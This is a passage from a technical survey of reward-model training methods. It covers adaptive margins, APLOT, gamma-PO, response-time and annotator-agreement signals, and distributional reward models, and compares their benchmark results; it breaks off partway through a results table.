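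### A bonus for predictable text

This margin changes sign when the label does, which a margin based on grades doesn't. Substituting it into the loss shows what follows:

$$d - m = (r_c - r_r) - (\ell_r - \ell_c) = (r_c + \ell_c) - (r_r + \ell_r).$$

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to $r + \ell$ instead of $r$. With enough data and a good fit, $r + \ell$ converges to the ordinary Bradley-Terry score, so $r$ converges to that score minus $\ell$. The reward model therefore learns people's preferences plus a bonus for predictable text.

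In the earlier example of two stories, 73 of 100 people prefer the first, and the plain loss gives a gap of 1. If the first story's language-modelling loss is 0.6 lower than the second's, the gap grows to 1.6. If it is 0.6 higher, the gap shrinks to 0.4. If it is more than 1 higher, the second story scores above the first, even though most people prefer the first.

The bonus can be useful in role-play because a language model given the character's profile and the dialogue so far should predict a line in the character's voice better than one in somebody else's. This ability comes from pretraining and needs no preference labels, so the bonus could help most with characters that the labelled data doesn't cover.

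The bonus is riskier for fiction in general, because a cliché is more predictable than a surprising line that works. The Kullback-Leibler penalty in reinforcement learning already favours text that is probable under the starting model, so the bonus favours predictable text a second time.

Developers can check for the bonus with pairs on which annotators split evenly. The more predictable response should score higher about half the time. If it scores higher much more often, adding $\ell$ back to the reward removes the bonus, although this may also remove any accuracy the bonus provided.

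### Entropy, length and gradients

The derivation of the margin starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ between the source of each response and the model's own predictions. The language-modelling loss estimates this divergence plus the source's entropy $H$, which measures how varied its text is. The margin is therefore

$$m = (D_r - D_c) + (H_r - H_c).$$

The derivation drops the entropy terms because they stay constant during training. Constants have no gradient, so they can be dropped from a loss, but dropping them here changes the size of the margin by an amount that differs between pairs. Suppose the margin is 0.6, and the rejected reply comes from a writer with an entropy of 2.3 per token and the chosen one from a writer with 1.9. Then 0.4 of the margin reflects the rejected writer's more varied prose, and only 0.2 reflects a poorer match with the model.

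Developers should also average the losses over tokens, because a summed margin would mostly measure length. Suppose the rejected reply has 100 tokens and a summed loss of 260, while the chosen one has 50 tokens and a summed loss of 100. The margin is 160, so the gradient weight is practically 1 at any realistic score gap. If the lengths are swapped, the sums become 130 and 200, the margin is −70 and the weight is practically 0, even though the chosen reply is still more predictable per token.

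They should also apply a stop-gradient to the margin, as Chittepu and colleagues did with theirs. Otherwise training can lower the loss by making the rejected text more probable and the chosen text less probable, which shrinks the margin. At the gap and margin in the example, this push has a weight of 0.52, compared with only 0.01 for the language-modelling loss that is supposed to protect the text-generating layer.

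### Agreement with human labels in role-play

For the 2025 version, the team built a dataset of 16,888 model-written dialogues with 1,108 characters. In one dialogue, a boy called Nobita begs the robot cat Doraemon for "memory bread" before an exam. Doraemon reluctantly gives in and warns him not to eat too much in the chosen reply, but refuses and stomps angrily in the rejected one. A reader could reasonably prefer either. The team also deliberately made rejected replies worse, for example by having Doraemon claim to be a different character or by cutting out gestures. Those changes make the comparisons clearer but less subjective.

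Separate reward models scored attractiveness and knowledge consistency (whether a reply fits what the character should know). The table shows how often each model agreed with human labels on characters from the training data and on new ones.

| Reward model | Knowledge, seen characters | Knowledge, new characters | Attractiveness, seen characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
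| Plain Bradley-Terry | 62.2% | 50.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Margin, no language-modelling term | 67.4% | 62.6% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Margin with language-modelling term | 73.8% | 63.4% | 73.6% | 59.2% |
| The same, plus unlabelled dialogues | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |

Adding both the margin and the language-modelling term raised agreement, averaged over seen and new characters, from 56.5% to 68.6% on knowledge and from 55.1% to 66.4% on attractiveness. The test had 1,000 pairs with seen characters and 1,000 with new ones, apparently split equally between the two qualities, so each figure in the table has an uncertainty of about 4 points. The improvements are much larger than that, but the plain model was a weak baseline because it did no better than guessing on new characters.

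On new characters, nearly all of the improvement came from the margin, which fits the idea that predictability carries over from pretraining. The language-modelling term added 6 to 9 points on seen characters but only about 1 on new ones.

The table has no row for a plain Bradley-Terry model with the language-modelling term and no margin. That comparison matters because such a term can help by itself. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for a small reward model in which adding one raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on held-out pairs from the training dataset and from 70.3% to 78.7% on a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Developers who try the act-adaptive margin should include a model with the term but no margin as a control.

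### Policies trained on these rewards

The team then used the reward models to pick chosen and rejected replies for DPO. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3,432 examples each in Chinese and English. Both benchmarks in the table measure role-play. The second uses GPT-4o to grade replies from 1 to 5. The rows with the margin leave out the unlabelled dialogues.

| Policy | CharacterEval | RoleplayEval, Chinese | RoleplayEval, English |
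|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before DPO | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| 7B, plain Bradley-Terry rewards | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| 7B, rewards with the margin | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| 32B, before DPO | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| 32B, plain Bradley-Terry rewards | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| 32B, rewards with the margin | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.08 |

The rewards with the margin produced better policies than the plain rewards on every reported score. Compared with the starting models, the results were mixed. The smaller policy improved clearly on CharacterEval but hardly at all on RoleplayEval. Its English empathy score fell from 3.90 to 3.72, perhaps because the reward models covered only knowledge and attractiveness.

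In a comparison on 200 dialogues, five people also preferred the larger policy, trained with the full method, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Doubao-Pro-Character. They didn't compare it with a policy trained on plain Bradley-Terry rewards, so their preferences are weak evidence that the margin itself helps.

### Smaller gains in the 2026 paper

In the 2026 paper, Fang and colleagues report that the margin improves Bradley-Terry reward models by 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-play. The general figure is close to the 2025 results, where the margin raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 87.4 to 90.5 on RewardBench and from 66.8 to 68.1 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with objectively correct answers.

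The role-play figure is less than half of the 11 to 12 points in the 2025 version. The weak baseline in 2025 is a likely reason, since it barely beat guessing and left a lot of room for improvement. The data may also have changed. Fang and colleagues state that the 2026 study relied on public benchmarks and synthetic data, including narratives that GPT-4o generated. A developer with a competent baseline would probably gain closer to 5 points than to 12.

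The general results also make it unclear what the margin improves. On RewardBench in 2025, the reasoning score rose by 6.8 points and the ordinary chat score by 0.6. On JudgeBench, coding rose from 59.5 to 66.7, but maths fell from 85.7 to 75.0. If the margin mainly corrected for ambiguous preferences, reasoning should not have gained the most, because its answers are right or wrong.

The 2025 version also tested margins that GPT-4o assigned directly to each pair. Training with these margins gave scores of 88.2 on RewardBench and 66.2 on JudgeBench. Both were lower than with the act-adaptive margin, and the JudgeBench score was also lower than with the plain loss. At least with GPT-4o, asking a stronger model how much better one response is worked less well than calculating the margin from likelihoods.

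### Larger margins for clear pairs

The margin can also come from the gap between a reward model's own scores for the two responses. In 2024, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained several reward models on the same comparisons and used their average score gap as the margin. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusted the margin according to the model's confidence in its rewards, as a cheaper alternative to human grades. Adaptive preference scaling, also from 2024, gives each pair its own scale instead of a margin, so that clear preferences can produce wider score gaps than ambiguous ones.

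The average gap of several reward models changes sign with the label, so the earlier algebra applies. The new model's gap converges to the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap plus the margin. If the earlier models had learned the correct gap of 1 for a 73% preference, the new model's gap is 2, which corresponds to 88%. As with a constant margin, the scores need rescaling before they are converted to probabilities.

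*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to DPO and its variants. Its method, γ-PO, starts from a fixed margin and shifts some of it from pairs with small gaps to pairs with large ones. For each pair, it chooses a margin that lowers the loss. Reducing any margin would do this, so a penalty keeps the margins close to equal shares of the total. Reducing the margin lowers the loss fastest on pairs with small gaps, so those pairs lose the most margin.

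Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with advice on work stress. Hiking at weekends scores 0.9 and stretching during breaks scores 0.8, so the pair is ambiguous and gets a small margin. Talking to friends scores 0.8 and getting drunk scores 0.1, so that pair gets a large margin.

The γ-PO paper connects its method to label smoothing, which treats every label as wrong with some small probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the fixed margin is 1, a pair has a gap of 0.5, and γ-PO lowers its margin to 0.6. The gradient weight falls from 0.62 to 0.52, the same reduction as label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The paper's formula equates the values of the two losses instead of their gradients, and for this pair it gives a negative $\varepsilon$, which can't be a probability. Comparing the gradients supports the paper's conclusion that ambiguous pairs get softer labels.

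In tests with four base models, γ-PO improved results by an average of 4.4% over the best competing methods. Its best version builds on SimPO, a DPO variant that uses a response's average log-probability as its reward. With Llama-3-8B, the average win rate rose from 44.1% to 47.1%. A reward model supplied the training labels by scoring five responses to each prompt, and the team kept only the best and worst. That procedure removes most pairs with similar scores before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs on which people's tastes differ.

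### Larger margins for hard pairs

Li and colleagues take the opposite approach. They argue that the plain loss overfits easy pairs and fails to separate similar responses, so their method, APLOT, aims to give larger margins to pairs that the reward model finds hard. For chosen response $i$ and rejected response $j$ in a training batch, they define a cost

$$C_{ij} = \gamma\,S_{ij} + (1-\gamma)\big(1-\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big),$$

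where $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two. The cost is high if the responses are similar or if the chosen one doesn't yet score much higher. Accuracy was best when $\gamma$ was 0.5. With that value, two similar stories ($S = 0.9$) with a score gap of 0.2 have a cost of 0.68, while two dissimilar stories ($S = 0.3$) with a gap of 3 have a cost of 0.17.

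APLOT doesn't use these costs directly. It first solves an optimal transport problem, which matches all the chosen responses in the batch with all the rejected ones at the lowest total cost, while using every response equally. The margin for a chosen response is the average cost of its matches, weighted by how much of each match the solution uses:

$$m_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\,C_{ij}.$$

This step partly works against the stated aim. The solution gives little weight to high-cost matches, and so to a hard pair's own rejected response. If the matching cost is 0.68 between a story and its own rejected response, and 0.30 between the story and a rejected answer about tax, the formula initially gives the tax answer about 40 times as much weight, before it adjusts the weights to use every response equally. The margin then depends mostly on unrelated responses that happen to be in the batch.

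The scale of the margin is also puzzling. The published formula gives each chosen response a total weight of $1/N$ in a batch of $N$ comparisons, and no cost exceeds 1, so no margin in a batch of 64 could be larger than 0.016. That is too small to have much effect. The code presumably rescales the weights, and anyone who reimplements the method from the formula needs to do the same.

A small model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 74.1 on RewardBench with APLOT, compared with 64.5 with the plain loss and 66.1 with a fixed margin of 1. The baseline figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. With Llama-3.1-8B, APLOT's advantage was much smaller, 92.1 against 91.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Applying APLOT to an existing strong reward model raised its score from 92.5 to 94.4, but the paper doesn't report a score for the same amount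 of extra training with the plain loss.

A simpler version that adds up the costs without the matching step also learned faster than the baselines. Its final accuracy on held-out comparisons was between the baselines' and APLOT's. Much of the benefit may therefore not depend on optimal transport.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the reward model stays reliable when a policy is heavily optimised for high scores. They used it to pick the best of up to 405 responses and graded the winners with a larger reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the grades kept rising with APLOT but levelled off or fell with several baselines. In a reinforcement learning run, the policy trained with APLOT averaged 58.6 on nine benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for a policy trained with an existing reward model. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, which depend little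 on taste.

Deng, Feng and Lei (2026), in *AMaPO*, also concentrate on hard pairs, but they train the policy directly. They argue that existing margins make the model overfit pairs it already ranks correctly and underfit pairs it ranks wrongly. Their margin strengthens the gradient for wrongly ranked pairs and weakens it for the rest. They report better ranking accuracy and better policies on standard benchmarks.

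### What each choice assumes about the labels

When a label contradicts the reward model's scores, either could be wrong. Enlarging the margin on hard pairs treats the label as correct and pushes the scores harder to match it, while enlarging it on clear pairs relies more on the scores and reduces the label's influence.

The better choice depends on how common labelling errors are. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are right, but annotators sometimes click the wrong button. The table shows the probability that a label contradicting the scores is such an error.

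| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | 1% of labels are errors | 10% of labels are errors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | 23% |
| −3 | 17% | 69% |

When annotators are careful, most labels that contradict the model are real preferences worth learning from, but when they are careless, the labels that contradict it most strongly are mostly mistakes. A method that concentrates on hard pairs then gets much of its training signal from those mistakes. The model's scores are also unreliable early in training, which is a reason to start with the plain loss and add a score-based margin later.

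Subjective preferences complicate this choice because a label can contradict the scores without either being wrong, as with the 27 of 100 people who prefer the second story. Two simple rules illustrate the effect on such a minority. One sets the margin to half the current score gap, which favours clear pairs, and the other sets it to minus half the gap, which favours hard pairs.

| Margin rule | Final score gap | Preference that the gap implies |
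|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1 | 73% |
| Half the gap | 2 | 88% |
| Minus half the gap | 0.67 | 66% |

The first rule treats part of the minority as noise and exaggerates the majority's lead, while the second gives the minority more influence than its share of the votes. The published methods use more complicated margins, but the effect should go in the same direction wherever the margin grows or shrinks with the score gap.

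Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels don't settle which approach handles noise better. Sun and colleagues flipped some of the training labels at random and compared γ-PO with a fixed margin on Mistral-7B. γ-PO's advantage was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. If γ-PO worked mainly by discounting bad labels, its advantage should have grown with the noise, but it didn't. γ-PO was the best method on average in all three cases, but with flipped labels its lead over the next-best method was 0.4 points or less, well within the benchmarks' uncertainty.

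*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model to control how DPO treats individual pairs, and it shows a similar pattern. In a test on generating text with a given sentiment, it beat the next-best method by up to 33.3% on high-quality data and up to 10.5% on low-quality data.

APLOT did well with flipped labels, although it should do badly with them if it concentrates on hard pairs. With 20% label noise, its average accuracy over three test sets was 76.2%, compared with 72.4% for the plain loss, 74.0% for a fixed margin and 75.2% for the best alternative. Most of its gain over the plain loss came from one of the three test sets, and on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general preference dataset, the gain was only 0.3 points. The matching step may explain why APLOT did well despite the noise, because it keeps a pair's own difficulty from affecting its margin much.

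Randomly flipping labels simulates careless clicking but not differences in taste, which recur whenever similar people judge similar responses. A more relevant test would be to train the reward model on comparisons with several votes each, then check whether the probabilities implied by its score gaps on new pairs match the vote shares. If a margin raises accuracy on pairs where annotators agree but pushes predictions on split pairs towards 90%, it makes the model worse at representing subjective preferences, whatever its benchmark score.

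## Reading preference strength from response times and agreement

A margin computed from a model's own predictions adds no new evidence about people. Ordinary annotation can provide two further signs of preference strength, response times and agreement between annotators. The software can record how long each choice took, and datasets with several labels per pair show how many annotators agreed. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe a robust pattern in which people choose more slowly and less predictably between options of similar value. People also slow down when they are unsure how good the options are, so a slow answer may reflect doubt rather than a weak preference.

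*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* fitted a model to people's response times, without using their choices, to estimate how they preferred to divide points between themselves and someone else.

### The drift-diffusion model

That study used the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain choices and response times together. A judge gathers noisy evidence about two responses, and the running total drifts towards the better one at an average speed $v$, the difference in utility. When the total reaches $a$ or $-a$, the judge picks the corresponding response. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

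$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(2av), \qquad E[T] = \frac{a\tanh(av)}{v},$$

where $E[T]$ is the average decision time. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2av$. The table sets $a = 1$, so that two equally good responses take one unit of time on average.

| Score gap | Probability that the better response wins | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
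| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Response times could help most where annotators nearly always choose the same response. As the reward gap grows from 5 to 10, the win rate barely changes but the response time halves. The win rate is more informative for small gaps, since it changes a lot between 0 and 1 while the time hardly changes.

When $a = 1$ and choices are coded as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals $v$. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this ratio, but its method required repeated answers to the same question to estimate the averages. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this repetition by predicting the average time for each pair, with a loss designed so that small errors in those predictions have little effect on the rewards. Their method beat the plain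 logistic loss on pairs of images, but an existing scoring model had generated both the choices and the times using the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the result doesn't show that the method works with human response times.

### Recovering average utility

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that response times can provide the information about average utility that choices lack, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice.

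In the college example, 80% of users prefer the essay tips to the Pell Grant information by 1 point of utility, and 20% prefer the grant information by 9. If these differences are the drift speeds and $a = 1$, users who prefer the grant information take 0.11 units of time on average, and those who prefer the tips take 0.76. The estimator multiplies each choice by a weight based on its response time, about 8 for a choice made in 0.11 units and 0.4 for one made in 0.76. As the number of choices grows, the average of these weighted choices converges to the true difference in average utility, which is 1 point in favour of the grant information, even though about 70% of the choices favour the tips.

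The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. Someone who needs only half as much takes a quarter as long to choose between two equally good responses, and the estimator would overstate the strength of their preferences as a result. Annotators could also gain influence by answering quickly.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people chose between money now and more money later. Its estimated preference direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for the Bradley-Terry fit. This is a small gain on a task with two simple attributes and almost nothing to read.

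### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among similar comparisons, a faster answer or wider agreement usually means a stronger preference. It does not model the decision process.

1. Group comparisons for which the signal is comparable, for instance all those by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest.
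3. Add an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps reproduce the ranking.

The last step uses the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by picking one item at a time. Each remaining item's chance of being next is proportional to the exponential of its score. Here the items are whole comparisons, and a comparison's score is its score gap $d$. For $k$ comparisons and the anchor, the probability of the ranking is

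$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{d_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{d_i}},$$

where the 1 in the denominator is the anchor's $e^0$. The loss is $-\log P$. Every chosen response has to beat its rejected one for its comparison to rank above the anchor, so the loss learns the direction of each preference as well as its strength.

Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate this with four comparisons by one annotator, with score gaps of 1.7, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The probability of the ranking is

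$$\frac{5.47}{13.30} \times \frac{2.72}{7.83} \times \frac{2.46}{5.11} \times \frac{1.65}{2.65} = 0.043,$$

about five times the 1 in 120 chance of a random order. The table shows how strongly the plain loss and the ranking loss push each gap up, calculated from these numbers.

| Response time | Score gap | Push from the plain loss | Push from the ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
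| 1.7 s | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 1.7 s | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 2.3 s | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.28 |

Unlike the plain loss, the ranking loss widens the reward gap most for the fastest choice and shrinks it for the slowest one, even though the model already gives the higher reward to the response that annotator chose. The two comparisons with equal response times get very different updates only because the ranking has to put one of them first. In practice, the method avoids this by splitting any group that contains ties, so that no ranking includes two equal times.

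With only one comparison in a group, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 1} = \sigma(d),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry probability. Developers can therefore put any comparison that lacks a strength signal in a group of its own and train on it as usual.

### Tests with simulated annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues first trained small networks, each on 50 simulated comparisons, with 100 runs per condition. To imitate fast and slow annotators, they divided the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's response times by a random factor. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new comparisons.

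| Simulated choices and times | Plain Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | Without grouping | With shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the plain model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. It also recovered the sizes of the true utility differences better, as measured by the Pearson distance correlation, which the same paper introduces.

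Informative response times raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by about 9. Grouping mattered almost as much. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the version without grouping as slightly better than the plain model, but the accuracies they report for it are 4 to 6 points lower. Grouping did no harm when every simulated annotator worked at the same speed, so it is a low-risk precaution.

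### Tests on MultiPref

The team then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, which records annotation times and whether each preference was slight or clear. To imitate ordinary preference data, they drew one of the four labels for each comparison. They repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds and also tested the models on RewardBench 2.

| Training method | Accuracy on MultiPref | RewardBench 2 score |
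|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, three passes over the data | 70.9% | 52.6 |
| Plain loss, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1 |
| ResponseRank, random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 72.4% | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 75.4% (with half the data) | 55.6 |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over the plain loss with three passes. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). A third of the comparisons got no benefit from stated strength, because the method couldn't pair them with comparisons of a different grade. Response time did no better than random rankings, and both scored about 5 points below the plain loss.

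Random rankings beat the three-pass plain loss on MultiPref itself, which suggests that the ranking loss reduces overfitting regardless of the signal used to rank comparisons. It may do this partly by shrinking the score gaps. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer one of the responses in every comparison, and developers rank the comparisons in random pairs. The ranking loss is then lowest at a gap of 0.63, compared with 1 for the plain loss, and the Bradley-Terry model would convert the smaller gap to a 65% preference. Developers who need probabilities from a model trained this way have to recalibrate its scores.

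The benefit of agreement doesn't seem to come merely from using more labels. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the same agreement scores as soft labels in the plain loss, the RewardBench 2 score rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. But the gains from ranking came mostly in the safety, maths and ties categories, so they are weak evidence about stories or tone. The team did not train a language model on these rewards.

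### Why response time failed

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation form makes MultiPref's response times less informative about preference strength. The times cover the whole task, including questions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, a strength rating and written justifications, so the time a person took to prefer one response is only a small part of the total.

Reading time makes it harder to infer preference strength from response times. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement among annotators. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05, so much of the little information that response times gave about agreement came from length. Sawarni and colleagues also note that the time people need before they start deciding may depend on the text, whereas researchers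 often treat it as constant for images.

Annotators who rush are another risk because, without grouping by annotator, the method treats all their labels as strong preferences, including the careless ones. Grouping corrects for a person's usual speed but not for fatigue or a few hurried clicks.

Response times could still be useful with a simpler form. Developers could show two responses, record the time of the first click, and ask any further questions afterwards. Before training on the times, they should use the audit pairs that several people labelled to check that each annotator's faster choices go with higher agreement. Training once with shuffled times would then show whether any gain comes from the information in the times.

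### What agreement measures

The idea that agreement reflects a clear difference in quality predates ResponseRank. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) illustrate it with imitations of the Mona Lisa. People should agree more readily on which copy is better if the difference is obvious. On matters of taste, though, people can agree because they share the same mild preference.

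Kaufmann and colleagues' score combines annotators' votes with the stated strength of each preference. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, votes for the other response are subtracted, and the total is divided by the number of annotators. A story scores 0.5 if four annotators slightly prefer it, or if three clearly prefer it and one clearly prefers the other story, so the score doesn't distinguish slight but unanimous preferences from clear but divided ones.

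Readers' stated preference strengths still help. In the earlier examples, 99% of readers slightly preferred a story without a typo, while 70% were deeply moved by a story that the other 30% found slightly worse than its rival. Votes alone give scores of 0.98 and 0.40, which makes the typo look more important. If the moved readers call their preference clear and everyone else calls theirs slight, the scores become 0.49 and 0.55, so the moving story scores higher.

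A minority with strong preferences fares worse. For the college users, the score is 0.2 in favour of the essay tips, because 80% prefer them slightly and 20% clearly prefer the grant information. The ranking still favours the tips, but only weakly. Response times could in principle reverse the ranking, but only if they measured preference strength far better than they did in MultiPref.

The method also ignores whether the sampled label matches the majority. If three annotators clearly prefer one story and the fourth clearly prefers the other, there is a 25% chance of drawing the dissenting label, and the method ranks it as highly as a label from the majority. Correcting for this slightly improved accuracy on MultiPref but slightly lowered the RewardBench 2 score.

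### When the signals are free

Response times take almost no effort to record, and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments designed for other purposes often have usable time stamps. According to Echenique and colleagues, language-model datasets seldom include them, though MultiPref does.

Using agreement requires no extra labelling only if developers already have several labels per pair. ResponseRank matched the plain loss on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needed four labels instead of one, or 2.8 times as many labels in total. With the same number of labels, the plain loss could use four times as many pairs. Trained on the full set, the plain loss scored 52.6, while ResponseRank scored 37.7 with 20% of the pairs and 41.2 with 30%. On MultiPref's test set, ResponseRank did better, scoring 74.5% and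 75.0% against 74.2% for the better of the two plain models.

Developers paying for new labels therefore have to choose between wider coverage and more reliable judgements of the same kind of text. If they already have several labels for some pairs, they can rank those pairs by agreement and train on the rest with the plain loss. Agreement scores from few annotators are noisy, and this noise harms long rankings most. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled half the scores, ResponseRank with full-length rankings did worse than the plain loss, while rankings of two comparisons were much less affected.

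## Letting the score vary with the person and the context

Margins, weights and strength rankings change how far apart two scores are, but each response still gets the same score for everybody. Developers can relax this constraint in three ways, each needing more information than the last. A reward model can predict a range of scores from ordinary comparisons, take a description of the situation as input, or use an annotator's past choices to infer whose taste to predict.

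### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a probability distribution for each response. The distribution is meant to cover the values the response takes as the hidden context varies. In the mean-and-variance form, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

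$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. This is Thurstone's model with independent noise, so it can fit his handwriting example, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits. Give specimens B and C a mean of 1 and specimen A a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 1.5 for C. B and C then split the judges evenly, but B beats A 92% of the time and C beats A only 74% of the time.

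The categorical form divides the scale into evenly spaced values and gives each value a probability. The chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the probability that $a$ has the higher value, plus half the probability of a tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the distributions to test a dataset for hidden context. They calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within responses}}.$$

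A low value means that much of the variation in scores comes from something other than the text. For the three handwriting specimens it is 0.20. On HH-RLHF, the mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models gave lower values when the criteria were mixed, but 0.53 was the mean-and-variance model's value for the combined data and the categorical model's value for harmlessness alone. The test therefore needs a reference value from the same kind of model, trained on labels that follow one criterion.

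### Wide spread or small gap

If 60% of annotators prefer one of two stories, a gap of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 explains the vote as well as a gap of 1 with a standard deviation of 4. Comparisons with other stories can distinguish between these explanations, as they do for the handwriting specimens. But preference datasets rarely compare a response more than once, so the network must generalise from similar texts to learn the spread.

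*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proved that comparisons alone never fully determine the means and variances. The predictions stay the same if a constant is added to every mean, or if every mean and standard deviation is multiplied by the same number. Neither change affects $r^2$ or the ranking of the responses, but the unit of reward is arbitrary, so developers have to fix the scale before they choose the weight of the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

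The categorical form leaves more undetermined. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first of two stories, and a model places the first story at 5 on a nine-point scale. The second story could have a 73% chance of being at 4 and a 27% chance of being at 6, for an average of 4.54. The 27% could instead be at 9, which would raise the average to 5.35, above the first story's. Both versions fit the labels on this pair equally well, but their averages rank the stories in opposite orders.

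Asking annotators how strongly they prefer one story to another helps to separate the average difference in score from how much that difference varies between annotators. Suppose the difference is normally distributed across annotators with a mean of zero. Binary choices then split evenly, however widely opinions vary. But if a difference above 1.5 in either direction counts as a significant preference, 7% of annotators significantly prefer each story when the standard deviation is 1, and 31% do when it is 3.

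Zhang and colleagues trained their distributional reward model to match its predicted probabilities to all the annotators' grades. They counted score differences between −0.5 and 0.5 as ties, differences from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. During training, they also assumed that annotators' judgements of two responses are more closely correlated when more of them call the pair a tie. They flagged diverging pairs by comparing the gap between the two responses' mean scores with the two standard deviations.

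| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, binary choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, grades | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings from 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The paper's headline improvement of 0.16 is on MultiPref, where the AUROC rose from 0.458 with the Bradley-Terry model to 0.615. Guessing would score 0.5, so the improvement over guessing is only about 0.12. That is enough to help choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but too little to replace their labels. The version trained on binary choices lost much of its accuracy, so predicting a variance is a poor substitute for collecting grades.

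### Ratings and anchors

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's own vocabulary to produce the distribution. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 9, and the probabilities of the nine digits, rescaled to sum to one, become the distribution. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{i > j} p_c(i)\,p_r(j),$$

where $p_c(i)$ is the probability that the chosen response is rated $i$ and $p_r(j)$ the probability that the rejected one is rated $j$. The average rating is the reward. Using the most probable rating instead lowered accuracy by 8.7% to 17.5%, largely because it produced so many ties.

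The team also labelled responses as good, normal or bad, and used these labels to push the probability towards ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. They tested the method on 500 role-play questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The table shows the average of four accuracy measures.

| Method | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
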